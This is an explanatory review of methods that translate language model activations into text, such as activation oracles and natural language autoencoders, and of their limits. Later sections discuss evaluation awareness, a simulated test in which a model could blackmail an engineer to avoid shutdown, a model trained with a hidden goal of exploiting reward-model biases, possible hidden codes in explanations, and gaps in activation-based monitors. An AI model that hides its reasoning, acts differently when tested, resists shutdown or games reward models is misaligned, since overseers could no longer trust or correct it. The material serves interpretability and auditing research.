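The probe was wrong more often than a coin toss would be, probably partly because it read only the last token of each prompt and so predicted no change for features that were active only on earlier tokens. A probe that read every position might do better on those features, but it would still have no information about directions in which the prompts never vary.

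The tasks measured the probability of a known answer, such as "Turkish", and did not include judgements of sentiment. The argument about unseen directions also applies to sentiment, so a feature's agreement with thousands of labelled reviews may not show whether removing it would make the model's answer more favourable, less favourable or no different. Gradients take little compute and can help choose which features to test, but they are accurate only for small changes. Removing a strongly active feature is a large change, so researchers still have to remove it to check the prediction.

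## Turning a language model's activations into text (activation oracles and natural language autoencoders)

Newer methods describe a layer's activations without first splitting them into features. A second language model, often called a verbaliser, receives the full list of numbers the layer computed for a token and writes text about it. Here "activation" means that whole list, not the single number a unit produces.

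Descriptions generated from a language model's activations are the most like image captions, because each one concerns a single input rather than a unit's behaviour across thousands of inputs. But the model computes its activations from the input text, so a description can be correct about that text without revealing anything about what the model did with it.

### Training on questions with known answers

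The simplest verbalisers need no training. Patchscopes, for example, inserts an activation into a prompt for a copy of the same model and lets the copy continue the text. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead trained the verbaliser, much as other researchers train models to answer questions about images. This training requires activations paired with questions and correct answers, but people can't determine the answers by looking at the activations.

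Their solution was to put the answer in the text. For example, an instruction tells the target model, the one under study, to behave like a pirate. The verbaliser gets the resulting activations and a question about the assistant's tone, and the correct answer follows from the instruction. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes both the instructions and the question-answer pairs. The abstract of *LatentQA* calls the dataset "pseudo-labeled", which is accurate because each answer is a label for the text, and the researchers assume that the activations encode that answer.

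Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a wider mixture so that the verbaliser could handle questions unlike those it had learned from. They added seven yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task in which the oracle sees up to 20 consecutive activations and predicts the tokens before or after them. The last task needs no labels because the text itself supplies the answer. To feed an activation $v$ to the oracle, they add it to the oracle's own vector $h$ at a placeholder token, rescaled to the same length:

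$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

One test applied the oracle to 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a secret word such as "moon" without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best other interpretability method. The word was not in the text, so the oracle could not have copied it. But Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle is often wrong, and that it answers even when its confidence is low because it was not trained to express doubt.

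### Answering from the text alone

Earlier tests of verbalisers asked mostly about facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked whether the activations were needed at all. They gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, with no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact:

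| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Researchers trained a model to reconstruct the input text from a layer's activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer questions using the reconstructed text. This matched or beat the trained verbaliser on four of the six kinds of fact. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, which is called text inversion.

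A correct answer is then weak evidence about the target model. Suppose the target has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A verbaliser that recovers the word "Australia" and answers "Canberra" gets a point, although it misdescribes the target. If the target has learned the wrong answer to 20 of 100 such questions, a verbaliser that ignores the target's answers and always gives the true one scores 100, while one that always reports the target's answer scores 80. The benchmark ranks the less faithful verbaliser higher because its labels record facts about the world.

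To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues taught a target model facts about invented people that the verbaliser had never seen. In the first version of the data, the facts fitted the names, so a person with an Italian name might come from Italy. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people, and in the third the names and facts were both pure fantasy. These are the accuracies for country of origin:

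| Facts | Text and question only | Patchscopes | Verbaliser trained on LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained verbaliser did well only where the answer could be guessed from the name. When it read activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers still matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. In a reverse test, only the verbaliser had learned facts about a set of fantasy people, so the target's activations should have contained none for it to report. Its accuracy still ranged from 0.12 to 0.45, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so chance explains some of the correct answers, but 0.45 is hard to explain by chance alone.

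The zeros in the last row may not be entirely due to the verbaliser. A model that has learned someone's favourite food does not necessarily represent it in its activations for every text that mentions the person. Karvonen and colleagues point out that linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset.

In their version of the shuffled test, they gave the target only "My name is" followed by a name. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model. Text inversion can't recover the shuffled facts, because the prompt contains only a name. But an oracle that always guessed a popular sport or food would also score above zero. Running the same oracle on a model that never learned the facts would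 show how much of the 14% comes from guessing.

### Better questions for oracles

Karvonen later worked on *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that responds to these objections. It found that the answers to many LatentQA questions were probably hard to retrieve from the activations, and training on such questions teaches an oracle to guess. For the replacement dataset, a language model splits the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text.

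Switching to the new questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark, where chance is 0, from 0.244 to 0.310. All their changes together raised it to 0.435. They call the gain in capability marginal but the gain in usability substantial, because the answers became more specific and contained fewer made-up details.

An oracle's results also depend on how researchers run it. On a yes-or-no test for detecting flattery, an earlier oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "no". Its AUC was 0.83, so the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" still contained information. On another task, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it saw only the last activation and 2.10 when it saw the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen's when it was asked the same question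 with the full text, which is some evidence that an oracle can provide information beyond the text.

Asking the same question several times helps filter out invented answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues took ten answers for each item and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle gave an answer for only 19.4% of the items. Checking for agreement does not catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time, such as naming the wrong capital because it knows the right one.

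### Natural language autoencoders

Question-and-answer training requires examples where somebody already knows what the activation should contain. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the known answer with a round trip. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both made from copies of the target model:

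1. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation $z$ of under 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only this explanation and produces a new activation $R(z)$.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

An SAE has the same goal but passes the information through a list of feature activations, whereas an NLA passes it through ordinary prose. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with that of always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

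$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the explanation as input and the original activation as target. The verbaliser is harder to train because gradients can't pass through its choice of words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with $-\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$ as its reward. For the open models, it writes several explanations of each activation. If their errors are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, training makes the first more probable and the last less probable. For Gemma-3-27B, one of the open models, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The NLAs in the main evaluations reached 0.6 to 0.8.

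### Where labels remain

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads a text that breaks off at a random point and lists the features that a language model would be "thinking about" there. For a text that breaks off partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude notes that the model has to complete the name. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

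Claude is never given the activations, so these summaries are captions of the text that include another model's prediction of what matters in it. They replace human labels on the inputs. NLAs are label-free in the looser sense, because nobody has labelled the activations themselves, but not in the stricter sense if machine-made labels count. The reinforcement learning that follows uses no labels.

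The format of the starting summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists through training, and the researchers acknowledge that the prompt introduces unknown biases. The summaries alone give an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, roughly half of the final figure, so captions of the text already account for much of the reconstruction. The later gain could come from details of the model's processing, more details of the text, or both, and the FVE does not distinguish between them.

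### Known answers and hidden codes

The researchers tested the explanations in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation makes it clear. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. This NLA had a lower FVE than the NLAs for the two smaller models but did best in four of the five settings, so a higher FVE in one model than in another does not indicate better explanations.

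Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks. Li and colleagues' objection to earlier benchmarks therefore applies here too, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the tasks only to compare NLAs with one another. However, an NLA reads a single activation. Li and colleagues could reconstruct a text accurately from all of a layer's activations, but less accurately from just one.

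An explanation could also pass information to the reconstructor through a hidden code, such as the order of its paragraphs or the choice between two synonyms. To test for this, the researchers gave the reconstructor explanations whose points had been shuffled, or which had been paraphrased or translated into French. Each change lowered the FVE only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, as expected when information is removed.

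These tests make a code in the wording or order of the explanations unlikely, but they could miss a code in the content. In one explanation, the NLA for Opus 4.6 claimed that the text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. If the verbaliser had learned to mention a white jacket whenever a text was playful, a French translation of the explanation would still mention the jacket. The reconstructor could still use it as a sign of playfulness, but a human reader would be misinformed about what the text said.

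### False claims about the text

Such inventions, or confabulations, are common. The researchers ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts, had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract every checkable claim from the explanations, and compared the claims with the texts. Broad themes were right more often than specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation might correctly identify the subject but name a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though reconstruction improved.

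One way to look for false claims is to delete one claim at a time and measure how much the reconstructor's error grows, since a claim that doesn't reflect the activation should contribute nothing to the reconstruction. If the error is 0.15 with the full explanation and 0.19 without the sentence on Korean records, that sentence reduced the error by 0.04. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge whether a single claim was true.

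False claims can also help the reconstructor. Deleting a false claim related to the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. The name of the wrong chronicle still points towards Korean history, so it can help the reconstructor even though it misleads a reader. The score that trains the verbaliser therefore does not measure truth. This weakness differs from that of reference-based caption scores, which reward resemblance to what people wrote.

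Claims that also appeared in the explanations of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. However, the same verbaliser explains every token and neighbouring activations are similar, so it may also repeat mistakes.

All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked that way, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't assume that the same patterns hold for these claims. They look for themes that recur across explanations and then look for independent evidence. They also found that SAE features generally supported the explanations, though the explanations were often more specific than the features.

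In one of their cases, the explanations led to independent evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, sometimes before the prompt gave any plausible reason to, and they rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English whose answers had stayed in the original language, and they found such data when they looked. This doesn't prove that every sentence of the explanations is correct, but a caption of an English prompt would probably not have led them to look there.

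### Steering with edited explanations

If an explanation captures something the model uses, changing the explanation should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. The reconstructor makes such an experiment easy, because it turns any text into an activation. Given an original explanation $z$ and an edited version $z'$, the researchers compute the difference and add it to the model's activation, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

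$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z) \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

They tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. In the explanation, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some lines made little sense.

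Adding a mouse direction could just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one. The researchers then edited the explanation so that even numbers earned a penalty, and Opus gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector. The edit replaced one word about rewards and added no request for odd numbers, so the effect must have gone through a further step in the model. However, the behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

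Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a change in the activation that affects the model. They are weaker evidence that the original explanation was right, because the same mouse direction might make the model end a poem with "mouse" even if the explanation never mentioned a rabbit. Trying the edit on such a poem would test this. A stricter experiment replaced the activation entirely with the reconstruction of the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

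### Measuring evaluation awareness

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. A model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. When they don't, there is no record of whether they suspected one, so researchers have no label to check an NLA's report against.

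In one simulated test, Opus 4.6 has the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In the transcript the researchers present, it does not, and it never mentions a test. One of the NLA's explanations reads "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The explanation could reflect a suspicion encoded in Opus 4.6's activations, or the verbaliser could have generated it because the story is odd.

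To measure awareness of being tested across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the explanations for those tokens. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

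They could not check the result against the truth, so they asked whether it moved as predicted when they changed something that should affect the model's suspicion. They did this in three ways:

| Change | Result | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of real use | More than 5% of transcripts aware in 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% of internal coding sessions | Tests read like tests |
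| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Up or down as predicted in all six tests | Steering changes the activations that the verbaliser reads |
| More realistic prompts | Equal or lower in all eleven tests, with several differences within the noise | The new prompts read less like tests |

In seven of the ten tests in the first row, no transcript contained a written suspicion. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

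The rule that one explanation in 50 is enough makes these percentages hard to interpret. If a share $p$ of explanations mentions a test, independently of one another, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

This is 4% for $p = 0.08\%$ and 26% for $p = 0.6\%$. The difference between coding sessions and SWE-bench may therefore come from about five more explanations in every thousand. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and say that a score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

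The grader's error rate on ordinary text must be lower than the 3% that the 97% agreement might suggest. By the same formula, wrongly flagging 3% of ordinary explanations would make 78% of ordinary transcripts count as aware. The actual figure was 4% or less, and both of the flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations.

Text inversion is a more serious worry. If the verbaliser recovered part of the text and itself inferred that it looked like a test, it would produce the results in the first and third rows even if the target model hadn't identified the text as a test. The researchers think this is less likely than when the target is asked a follow-up question, because the verbaliser receives only one activation and can't combine clues from the whole transcript. That seems reasonable, but they present it as speculation, and one activation late in a transcript may well encode that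 the text resembles a benchmark.

Steering helps with this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged. However, the researchers add the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. Awareness rises when they add a "this is a test" direction, but this mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect the direction. The drop when they steer the other way is more informative, because it suggests that the unsteered explanations also depended on that direction.

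Together, the three results are evidence that the measure tracks some internal information about whether a situation is a test. They do not show that the model acts on that information. One could test this by sampling many responses to the same prompt and checking whether those whose explanations show awareness of being tested are also better behaved. One could also check whether steering the model away from this awareness makes blackmail more common in transcripts the NLA had flagged.

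In the blackmail test, however, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Choosing 50 tokens from several thousand will miss a short passage, but even the explanations for tokens next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. An NLA's failure to find awareness is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

### Finding a hidden motive

In one auditing experiment, researchers trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to have a hidden goal, so they knew what the audit should find. The target tries to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. It learned about these biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. For example, it puts chocolate in recipes because the study lists a preference for this among the biases. An AI agent questioned the target and tried to find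 the common cause of its odd habits.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Some explanations named the Oxford study, although the NLA's training texts did not include it. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the target model, so it already contained information about the study and could have named it without reading it from the activations. Li and colleagues found the same problem with their fantasy people.

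There is some evidence against this. NLAs trained at a later layer of the same target named individual biases but did not mention reward models. A memory that came with the copied weights should not depend so much on the layer. A more direct test would be to give the verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that was never trained on text about the study. The distinction may hardly matter to an auditor, since the verbaliser's memory also came from the target.

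### Checkable texts and use in monitoring

Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, criticizes NLAs because a prose explanation cannot be run through the target model to see whether it fits. Feng instead trains a model to write example texts, rewarding it for the cosine similarity between the activation it was given and the one the target model produces on its text. Anyone can check a text by running the target model on it, without a trained reconstructor. Feng reports that this approach reproduced new activations of Qwen3.6-27B better than an NLA did, and identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well.

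However, we can check only the similarity, not the meaning. The method gives a describer better examples, but the describer still has to work out which part of the text produced the match and write the description. The same is true of the images that activate a unit most.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made such tools more central to its work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 3, 2026) announced that the team was moving away from the long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work and towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of its reasoning.

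Lindsey considers translating activations into text tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors in production that build on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The blackmail results give one reason for caution. After a false alarm, someone spends time reading a transcript, but if the explanations omit a suspicion encoded in the model's activations, nobody may read the transcript.
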